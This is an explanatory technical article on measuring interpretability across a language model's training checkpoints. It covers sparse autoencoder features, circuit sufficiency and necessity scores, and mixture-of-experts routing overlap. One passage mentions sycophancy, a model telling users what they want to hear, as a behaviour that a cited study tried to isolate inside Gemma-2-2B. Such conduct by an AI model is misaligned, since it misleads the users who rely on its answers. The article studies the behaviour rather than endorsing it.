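# Tracking interpretability metrics across training checkpoints, and what fine-tuning and preference optimisation do to them

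## Checkpoints, training stages and what counts as a regression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many thousands of small steps. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its output in terms of internal parts that a person can recognise. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of this research on language models examines a model at the end of its first long stage of training, although the models people use have usually been trained further.

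A developer can measure the same internal property at every checkpoint and plot it alongside the loss curve (the model's average prediction error over time). An interpretability regression is a worsening of that property between two checkpoints that is larger than both measurement noise and the difference between two runs of the same training recipe.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and its academic partners, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints from every training stage. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large and varied body of text to raise the probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

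Mid-training keeps that objective but shifts the data towards mathematics, code and instruction-style text, usually alongside some general text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text it can handle.

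Post-training covers everything after that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers to make those answers more probable. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this stage as encouraging traits such as following instructions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to a reference model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a second model trained on human judgements or from a program that checks the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its project used a program because code could verify the answer to every prompt, which avoided a separate reward model whose errors might swamp the training signal.

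The order varies between developers. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Mellum 2 went straight from SFT to RL. One experimental branch of Olmo 3 started RL from the base model, without SFT.

Each stage always starts from weights that an earlier one produced. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained the later stages of the older OLMo 2, SFT started from the end of mid-training, DPO from the final SFT model, and RL from the final DPO model. A DPO checkpoint therefore carries the effects of SFT, and comparing it with the base model measures both stages at once. Isolating DPO requires comparing it with the SFT checkpoint it started from. For several public model families, both checkpoints can be downloaded, so the comparison requires no training. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled separate base,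 SFT and DPO releases for Olmo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

Released endpoints are much coarser than a training record, though. Pythia, an older suite that many interpretability studies use, has 154 pretraining checkpoints per model, at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. The OLMo 2 reruns saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 in RL, which is closer to what a study of post-training needs.

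### What there is to measure inside a model

A language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of its input, and each layer updates that list. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, transform the list at a single position. Most individual numbers in the list, or "neurons", respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

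A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of many activation values, that responds to one recognisable kind of input. The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. For example, features for cricket and tax law can share neurons because the two subjects rarely come up together.

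Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of the larger one. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list, the dictionary:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

where the *f*s are the dictionary entries and the *c*s record how strongly each one fires. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, introduced, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many entries. One entry they found in a small Pythia model fires almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activations, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", which is what one would expect of a part that handles "let's"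 and possessives. It did not fire on all apostrophes, however; two other entries covered the ones in "they'll" and "don't". So the dictionary does not necessarily cut the world where a person would cut it, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats its entries only as candidate estimates of the features that the model really has.

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit describes how it does something: it is a subset of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out one task. The standard example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, Tigges and colleagues fed the model this sentence but overwrote everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink. If the model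 still answers "Mary", the circuit suffices for the task. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, and searched only among circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections. (How to compute such a share, and how the answer depends on the method of overwriting, is a subject for the next section.)

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can also track how the router assigns tokens to experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. The router is a small component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. In a layer with 64 experts where the router picks two, the token "mg" in a prescription might go to experts 5 and 31 at one checkpoint, and to experts 5 and 40 a thousand steps later. An expert may not have a speciality that a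 person could name, but if inputs keep changing experts, any description of what expert 31 does goes out of date.

### Why the loss curve is not enough

The loss is averaged over an enormous amount of text, which can hide abrupt changes. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context and found that each tends to fall in one fairly abrupt drop. The drops come at widely different times, so their average falls smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves. This separated the digit positions but did not pick out the skill of carrying a digit. The grouping revealed that skill only after they also split each example's loss according to the direction in which the weights were moving,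 which suggests that even a single example's loss curve can mix several internal events.

A more basic problem is that loss depends only on the model's output, and very different internals can produce the same output. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues show this in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which follows subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet *are*") through the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten runs of a smaller one. The large model got 99.0% of sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, 141,000 steps later. Its behaviour changed little over that period, but control of agreement passed from two attention heads early on to a different head later.

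The number of neurons involved also changed. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues estimated the smallest group of neurons, at the position of the subject noun, that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In the large model, this group contained 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Eighteen of the 21 were still in the group at the final checkpoint. A smaller group is easier for a person to study, so the mechanism became more readable and then less so, but accuracy did not reflect these changes.

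Training loss cannot be plotted as a single curve from pretraining through post-training, because it measures something different at each stage. In pretraining it measures error on general text, in SFT it measures error on example answers, and in DPO it is computed from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An interpretability metric computed on a fixed set of texts can be tracked across all three stages, although a drop in it still needs explaining.

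### Three explanations of a worse score

In a hypothetical case, a researcher trains an SAE on the base model's activations at layer 12 and finds a feature that responds to drug doses, such as "200 mg twice daily". It fires on 940 of a fixed set of 1,000 sentences that mention a dose. The developer then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations. When the researcher applies the same SAE, unchanged, to the new checkpoint, the feature fires on only 310 of the sentences. On a stricter set of texts, it might fall below the threshold for a live feature and be counted as dead.

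Perhaps the SAE no longer fits the model's activations. Fine-tuning has turned the dose direction slightly, and the old entry, which still points in the original direction, now misses most of it. When the researcher continues training the SAE on the new activations, the entry fires on 930 sentences again, so the model has kept its representation of doses.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on the models' own generated text, and trained matched copies on real text. An SAE from before the first round reconstructed the self-trained models' activations increasingly poorly relative to those of the copies. In Gemma the effect was strong in a late layer and nearly absent in an early one. Training the SAE further on each new model removed most of the reconstruction gap. Using a simpler linear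 autoencoder in place of the SAE, they define the error that refitting can repair as the frozen dictionary's error minus that of the best adapted one. This difference is never negative, and it grows as the space the old dictionary covers tilts away from the space the new activations occupy. The study used continued training on self-generated text, with one run per lineage, so it shows how a dictionary can go stale but not how much SFT or DPO would degrade it.

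A second possibility is that the structure has moved. In the invented case, the refitted SAE reconstructs the activations well, but no entry fires on more than 400 of the dose sentences. A probe (a simple classifier trained to detect doses) does poorly using only the best one or two entries, but picks out 930 sentences using all of them. The information is therefore still at layer 12, but spread over many features. The structure could instead have moved to another layer, with a clean dose feature now at layer 15.

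Gupte and colleagues found the spread-out version in Pythia-160M. After refitting, probes on the top few entries stayed worse than in the comparison model, while probes on all entries did about as well. In Gemma the pattern was not consistent. Good reconstruction can coexist with poor features because rotating the dictionary's axes within the space they span changes neither the reconstruction nor what a classifier can read from all the axes together, yet information that was on one axis may now be spread across twenty. Relocation to other components is also well documented, at least in pretraining. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) looked at induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, in three models of about a billion parameters. The first and final sets of these heads shared only about a third of their combined members. In one of the three models,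 OLMo, this was because new heads joined and none left.

When structure in a model moves, whether that counts as a loss of readability depends on where it went. If a dose feature turns up intact three layers later, the researcher only has to find it again. A feature that has split into twenty weak ones is harder to read than before, even though the model has lost nothing.

Finally, the structure may be gone. In that case, no refitted dictionary has an entry for doses, and probes on the full activations of every layer do no better than guessing. We would then expect the model to do worse on questions about doses too. Neither Gupte and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report this; in both studies, what seemed to weaken in one place was still available in another. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier mechanistic studies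 of fine-tuning, which also mostly find that it reuses circuits from pretraining. These findings are a reason to demand more evidence for a claim that structure was lost than for a claim that it moved, as is the fact that a failed search covers only the places and methods the researcher tried.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Tigges and colleagues caution that probes can pick up features the model does not use. Only an intervention, such as overwriting the dose features and checking whether the answers change, can show that the model still uses them.

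### Which measurements, at which checkpoints

The practical question is which measurements, at which checkpoints, would tell these three explanations apart. A single score on a single pair of checkpoints cannot, because the frozen dictionary gives the same bad reading in all three cases. For the dose feature, the expected results would look roughly like this:

| Measurement after fine-tuning | Instrument no longer fits | Structure moved | Structure gone |
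|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dictionary | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Refitted dictionary, same layer | Dose entry returns | No single clear entry | No dose entry |
| Probe on all features, several layers | Finds doses | Finds doses | Near guessing |
| Old circuit of heads and MLPs, run alone | Still works | Fails if the task now uses other parts | Fails |
| New search for a circuit | Largely the same parts | Different parts | None that uses doses |

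The old circuit is made of attention heads and MLPs and does not depend on an SAE, so it is a useful check on the dictionary. If the dictionary's score drops sharply but the circuit still works, the dictionary is the first thing to suspect.

Measuring the effect of a training stage requires at least the last checkpoint before it and the last one within it. Several checkpoints in between help show whether a change was gradual or sudden. Course material from the Bau Lab recommends logarithmic spacing, close together at first and then further apart, which catches sudden changes with fewer checkpoints. For post-training, it would make sense to restart that spacing at each new stage, because the data and the objective change there.

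The developer also needs to repeat the stage at least once with a different random seed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times and compared which pairs of features were active together, on a scale where 0 means the same 10,000 strongest pairs and 1 means none in common. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, with only the seed changed. A developer with a single run could not have known that changing the seed alone could produce a distance more than half as large as the one from the base model.

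## Testing whether an explanation is still sufficient

Running an old circuit alone at a new checkpoint gives a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The score depends on several choices, which a developer has to make before the first checkpoint and then keep fixed.

In the task with John, Mary and the drink (the names task), the correct answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one, so any preference for "Mary" that remains when the circuit runs alone comes from the circuit. The usual measure of this preference is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate token, before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

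Write *m* for this score, averaged over many prompts. The simplest measure of sufficiency, which circuit papers usually call faithfulness, is a plain ratio:

sufficiency = m(circuit) / m(full model)

If the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit alone scores 3.4, sufficiency is 85%.

The plain ratio assumes that a model with nothing left intact would score zero, which is often false. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, subtract the score of the fully corrupted model from both halves:

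normalised sufficiency = (m(circuit) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing intact))

With the prompt pair above, the fully corrupted model should favour "John" about as strongly as the intact one favours "Mary". Its score is then about −4.0, and normalised sufficiency is 7.4 / 8.0, or 92.5%. Rai and colleagues instead replace the second "John" with a random name, which gives the model little basis for favouring either candidate. The baseline should then be near zero, and both formulas give about 85%. The choice of corrupted prompt alone can therefore change normalised sufficiency by seven or eight percentage points for the same circuit in the same model.

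Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros, or with an average over many texts, instead of values from a corrupted prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this choice can change both the circuit a search returns and its score. They also measured the effect of how strictly the circuit is tested, which is easier to overlook. A search returns a list of connections, such as the one from a particular attention head to a particular MLP. A strict test keeps only the listed connections intact, while a looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one listed connection. On a copying task in five Pythia models, the looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a developer switched from the looser test to the strict one halfway through a training run,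 the circuit's apparent accuracy could collapse even if the model had not changed.

### Loss recovered: the counterpart for a dictionary

A dictionary is supposed to cover everything in a layer's activations, not just one task, so researchers test it on ordinary text. They replace the activations *x* with the reconstruction x̂, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure the next-token loss. The share of loss recovered is

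loss recovered = (L(zeroed) − L(reconstructed)) / (L(zeroed) − L(original))

where L(zeroed) is the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 10.0. The dictionary then recovers 6.8 / 7.0, or 97%.

Zeroing a layer can damage the model so badly that the denominator becomes large and most usable dictionaries score close to 100%. If the frozen dictionary raises the loss to 3.5 at a later checkpoint, while the other two losses stay the same, loss recovered falls only from 97% to 93%, even though the loss added by the reconstruction rises from 0.2 to 0.5. That added loss is worth plotting next to the percentage, especially since fine-tuning usually also changes the original loss on the probe set, and therefore the denominator.

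The average can also hide a specific failure. Drug doses are rare in ordinary text, so a frozen dictionary could lose its dose entry with almost no effect on loss recovered. Computing loss recovered on the dose sentences alone would be more likely to catch this, but it would still not show whether a person can understand the entries. In the self-training study by Gupte and colleagues, information could spread over many features while the reconstruction stayed good, and loss recovered would also miss that.

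### Sufficiency and necessity

The scores above measure whether a circuit is sufficient. A circuit is necessary if the model fails the task when the researcher corrupts the circuit and leaves everything else intact. The whole model is trivially sufficient for anything it does, so a claim of sufficiency is informative only if the circuit's size is limited.

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary because other parts of the model can compensate for its loss. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers disabled important attention heads and backup heads contributed more. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, the names task may require an early MLP that processes every token, but nobody would expect that MLP to complete the sentence alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked both properties in setting up their copying study.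 The circuits had to reproduce the model's output closely, and corrupting them reduced accuracy to 0%. They note that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both properties.

A necessity test can reveal a change between checkpoints that a sufficiency test misses. Suppose an old circuit alone still scores 85% after fine-tuning, but corrupting it now removes half the model's score, where before it removed nearly all of it. The model has probably gained a second way to produce the answer. The old explanation still describes a working circuit, but a developer could no longer switch the behaviour off by disabling that circuit.

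### The old circuit, or any circuit

Researchers can test whether a task's circuit is still sufficient at step 50,000 in two ways. In an old-circuit test, the researcher takes the connections found at an earlier checkpoint, say step 10,000, and runs only those connections at step 50,000. This shows whether the existing explanation is still sufficient. In a new-circuit test, the researcher searches again at step 50,000, with the same size limit, and scores the circuit found. Only this test bears on whether the model has become harder to explain.

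| Old circuit at the new checkpoint | New search, same size | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The old explanation still holds |
| Fails | Passes | The task now depends on other parts, and someone has to redo the explanation |
| Fails | Fails | The task may need more parts than before, or the search missed a circuit |
| Passes | Fails | The search missed a circuit |

The result in the last row must come from a failure of the search, not from the model. If the old circuit passes, then a circuit of that size exists, and a good search would have found it or something better. Fast searches can miss circuits because they estimate the importance of each connection from gradients instead of testing it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a popular fast method, EAP-IG, with a slower one, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the output. In their larger models,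 ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy on the copying task, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. Rai and colleagues got much better results with EAP-IG on other tasks, with a median normalised sufficiency of 0.90 on the prompts each circuit came from. EAP-IG can therefore work, but a failed search is a reason to search again with a different method.

If both tests and the second search fail, the next step is to allow a larger circuit. A circuit that grows from 5% of the connections before fine-tuning to 12% afterwards is a worse explanation in the sense that it is larger, and its size can be plotted on the same chart as the score.

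Comparing the two lists of connections is a poor substitute for the old-circuit test, because searches are unstable even when nothing has changed. Rai and colleagues searched on two halves of the same dataset, and the two circuits shared only 58% of their combined connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, with three independent searches under each condition, and concluded that structurally different circuits were doing the same computation. A 50% overlap between an old and a new circuit is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

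The sufficiency score itself also needs unpacking. Suppose an old-circuit test on the names task gives these results:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Old circuit alone | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Sufficiency (plain ratio) | 85% | 70% |

Sufficiency fell by 15 points although the circuit grew stronger. The full model improved by 2.0 and the circuit by only 0.8, so most of the improvement depends on parts of the model that the old explanation leaves out. The circuit would pass at the earlier checkpoint and fail at the later one under the 80% threshold that Tigges and colleagues used. The explanation now covers less of the behaviour, but the mechanism has not decayed.

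Sufficiency can also rise while the model gets worse at the task. If the full model had dropped to 3.0 and the circuit to 2.9, sufficiency would have risen to 97%. A chart of sufficiency should always include both scores.

### Scores above 100%

A circuit can score higher than the model it came from. Rai and colleagues published 817 sufficiency scores from running each circuit on its own prompts and on related ones. Of these, 125 fell outside the range from 0 to 1, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49.

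One cause is that some parts of a model work against the right answer. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared in the text. Tigges and colleagues explain that in the model where researchers first mapped the names circuit, these heads make the correct name less likely. A circuit that leaves them out would prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. (In Pythia, the same kind of head turned out to help, by making the wrong name less likely.) A circuit that scores 110% is therefore missing something the model does, so it makes sense to treat 110% much like 90%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, do this by defining unfaithfulness as the distance of the normalised score from 1.

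The other cause is a denominator close to zero. Rai and colleagues had to drop one comparison because the fully corrupted model did almost as well as the intact one. Their score of 2.49 comes from that comparison, where resampling the test prompts could shift a score by about 122 percentage points. Wu and colleagues examined one subject-verb sentence in GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. A circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but some larger circuits scored around 80. Extreme values were associated with prompts on which the full model's output barely differs between clean and corrupted text. The absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts than on others, so the extreme values come from dividing by a tiny number.

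A simple precaution is to average the scores before dividing. Take two prompts with a baseline of zero, on which the full model scores 4.0 and 0.1 and the circuit scores 3.4 and 1.0. The separate ratios are 85% and 1,000%, which average 543%. Averaging the scores first gives 2.2 / 2.05, or 107%. This precaution does not help when the full model's score is near zero on every prompt, as it is early in pretraining. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found before the model can do the task generally mean little. The same warning applies if fine-tuning later makes a model unable to do the task.

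### Circuits over Pythia's pretraining

Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied how circuits develop in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only task performance. The study is still a useful history of circuit development, but they searched for a new circuit at each checkpoint and did not test earlier circuits on later checkpoints. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence of how quickly an old circuit stops being sufficient.

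The four tasks were the names task, subject-verb agreement, continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with the right pronoun, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732. The tasks had to be easy enough for small models. All but the smallest model reached about the same final performance, and beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner.

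The circuits formed early. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to pick a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training. They appeared during or just before the models learned the names task.

Individual heads did not always keep the same function afterwards. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", weakened towards the end of training as a head in a later layer strengthened. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

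Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method changed along with the heads. They first worked out the steps of the names circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect that a name has been repeated, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the remaining one, with copy suppression heads adjusting the result. The researchers then measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type at earlier checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were stable, generally above 50% and above 70% for the final step, so the model had kept the procedure while replacing some of the heads.

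An explanation in terms of roles ("a head that copies the unrepeated name") is likely to stay accurate longer than a list of particular heads. Testing the old circuit checks only the list. If that test fails, checking whether any of the remaining heads perform the missing role may be quicker than starting over.

Circuit membership was more stable in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern, so one jump in size between two checkpoints is not alarming by itself. The study covered a single model family, checked the procedure only for the names task, and stopped at the end of pretraining. A later section covers circuits before and after fine-tuning.

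### One task, several circuits

Recent work suggests that the circuit for a task can depend on how the question is worded, whereas the tests so far assume one circuit per task. The wording of prompts therefore matters when choosing a probe set.

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared variants that differed in one respect, such as word order, the number of names, or the use of "Person X" in place of a name. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of connections, then tested it on 200 new prompts from the same variant and from related variants. They counted a transfer as failed only if a circuit from another variant did worse than the tested variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain, a margin of 5.6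 percentage points for the median variant.

They compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. One of their tasks lists eight objects in eight boxes and then asks what a given box contains. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. The circuit for the eighth object did work on questions about the first. Replacing names with letters in the names task prevented transfer in either direction in all three models. But rewording an addition problem in Llama ("What is the sum of 20 and 40?", "How much is 20 plus 40?") made almost no difference.

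Wu and colleagues reached a similar view by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Models that other researchers had trained to use fewer connections still used different circuits for different templates. Because a task can be phrased in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

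Bayat Makou and colleagues found reason for caution when they varied only how common the words in the prompt were. The circuits again looked different from one condition to the next, but the connections specific to one condition also helped on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect the difference.

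Low overlap between circuits is therefore not enough to show separate mechanisms, which weakens Wu and colleagues' argument. Rai and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because they ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Overlap would have predicted the transfer failures poorly, since the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way and 0.58 for two halves of a single dataset. Together, the studies suggest that swapping in rarer or more common words is mostly harmless, but that changing the form of the prompt often matters. The 86 pairs that transferred only one way are still ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other.

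Pooling all the variants into one probe set does not solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the boxes task and searched for a single circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The search had put two mechanisms in one circuit, and nothing in the score gave this away. (It does not always happen. With a cruder search method, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on boxes.)

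A probe set for tracking checkpoints should therefore contain several forms of each task, and each form should be scored separately. If passive sentences make up a tenth of the set and fine-tuning changes how the model handles them, a pooled score will barely reflect the change. The full model's score on each form should also be recorded, because the ratio of the two scores is meaningless if the model can no longer do the task in that form.

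The corrupted prompts need to stay fixed too. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma-2-2B that kept the target prompts constant and changed only the prompts they were contrasted with. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were ordinary web or encyclopedia text, the method could no longer isolate the relevant features. The choice of contrasting prompts mattered more for some behaviours than for others.

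Post-training usually comes with a change in prompt format, which none of these studies tested. Developers usually give a base model plain text, but wrap a fine-tuned model's prompts in a chat format that marks the user's and the model's turns. Given the evidence above, a chat format could easily count as another variant. If a developer finds a circuit on plain text at the base checkpoint and it fails on chat-formatted prompts after SFT, the cause could be the training or the format. Testing the circuit at both checkpoints in both formats separates the two, provided the base model can do the task in the chat format.

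## Measuring whether inputs keep the same route through the model

In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can record exactly which experts the router chose for every token. This requires no dictionary or circuit search, so there is no separate tool that could become less accurate as the model changes. The hard parts are choosing what to compare the routes with and working out what a match means.

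When the token "mg" goes to experts 5 and 31 at one checkpoint and to 5 and 40 at another, as in the earlier example, one of the two choices matches, so the overlap is 50%. Averaging this over every token in the probe set gives a score for the layer. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, call this average router saturation when the second checkpoint is the last one of the training run:

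saturation at step t = average over tokens of (experts chosen both at t and at the end) / k

Here *k* is the number of experts that the router picks per token. Their model, OLMoE, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses 1.3 billion for each token, because the router picks eight of the 64 experts in each layer.

### Three reference points

Comparing each checkpoint with the final one shows how much of the final routing is already in place. The score reaches 100% at the end by definition, so a rise is expected and only the shape of the curve is informative. Developers cannot compute the score until training is over.

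Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one can be done during training and shows how fast the routing is changing. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, counting only the highest-scoring expert for each token. The result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, so the paper compares only runs with the same spacing. The method can also hide a slow drift. If 95% of tokens keep their expert at each of 20 checkpoints, and the 5% that move are a random set each time, only about 36% will have kept the same expert throughout (0.95^20). If the same 5% keep switching back and forth, about 95% will have kept it.

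The most useful reference for a post-training stage is the last checkpoint before it. *AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses this reference to study the fine-tuning of a forecasting model. The score starts at 100% and measures the share of the old assignments that remain.

All three comparisons assume that expert 31 at one checkpoint is the same component as expert 31 at the other. This holds within a training run and between reruns of a fine-tuning stage that start from the same weights, but not between two models pretrained from different random seeds, because their experts are numbered arbitrarily.

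### Correcting for chance

Two routers that pick eight of 64 experts at random will agree on one of the eight on average, an overlap of 12.5%. The usual correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and full agreement stays at 1:

corrected overlap = (measured − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for a chance level of 12.5% turns a measured 60% into 47.5 / 87.5, or about 54%, and a measured 80% into about 77%. If only the top expert counts, chance is 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and 60% becomes 59%. In a model that picks two of eight experts, chance is 25% and 60% becomes 47%. Raw scores from models with different numbers of experts are therefore not comparable.

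The 12.5% figure also assumes that the router uses all experts equally, which may not be true on a specialised probe set. Muennighoff and colleagues found an expert in OLMoE's first layer that received nearly all tokens from scientific papers. On a probe set of only such papers, the router would choose that expert at both checkpoints for almost every token. Even if it filled the other seven places at random, the overlap would be about 22%, and a measured 60% would fall to 49% after correcting for chance. A developer can estimate the right baseline by comparing each token's experts at one checkpoint with those of a different, randomly chosen token at the other.

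Some designs add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *On DeepSeekMoE*, trained language models of 158 million and 679 million parameters with 66 experts per layer. In the versions with shared experts, two are always on and the router picks six of the rest. Chance overlap is 9.4% for the six routed experts, but 32% if the count includes the shared pair. The count should leave out shared experts because their selection never changes.

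Overlap also counts all eight chosen experts equally, although the router weights their outputs unequally. Suppose the eighth expert receives 2% of the weight and a slightly different one replaces it. Overlap falls to 87.5%, yet 98% of the weight still goes to the same experts. Replacing the top expert, which might carry 40% of the weight, lowers overlap by the same amount. It seems sensible to report the top-1 score alongside the top-*k* score, or to weight the overlap. The router can also change how much weight each chosen expert gets even at 100% saturation, as Muennighoff and colleagues point out.

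### How early routing settles in pretraining

OLMoE's developers trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens and released checkpoints at every 5,000 steps. In *FLAME-MoE*, Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025) repeated the saturation measurement with a smaller training budget, on a model with 10.3 billion total parameters. The clearest routing results in Jha and colleagues' September 2026 study come from models with only 80 million active parameters.

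| Study | Active parameters | Compared with | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Final checkpoint, top 8 | Up to about 60% after 20 billion tokens, up to about 80% after 40% of training |
| Kang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Final checkpoint, top 1 to top 8 | Over 70% in most layers by the midpoint |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 million | Checkpoint 200 steps earlier, top 1 | Near chance at step 200, 60% at step 400, over 95% at the end |

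All three found that routing settles early, but after very different amounts of text. The first OLMoE measurement came after 20 billion tokens, which is only about 0.4% of OLMoE's training but almost as much as the 23.1 billion tokens Kang and colleagues used to train their largest model. It therefore came after most of the rapid change. The FLAME-MoE curves cover part of this earlier period, and overlap rises sharply in the first few thousand of about 11,000 steps. The OLMoE figures are for the layers that settled fastest, so the average over layers was lower.

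The two larger studies mostly agree that deeper layers settle sooner. In OLMoE, the first layer took much longer than the others. This can't be checked in FLAME-MoE, whose first layer has no experts, or in the results from Jha and colleagues, who average over layers. Averaging can hide a regression. If one of 16 layers drops from 90% to 40%, the mean falls by only about three points.

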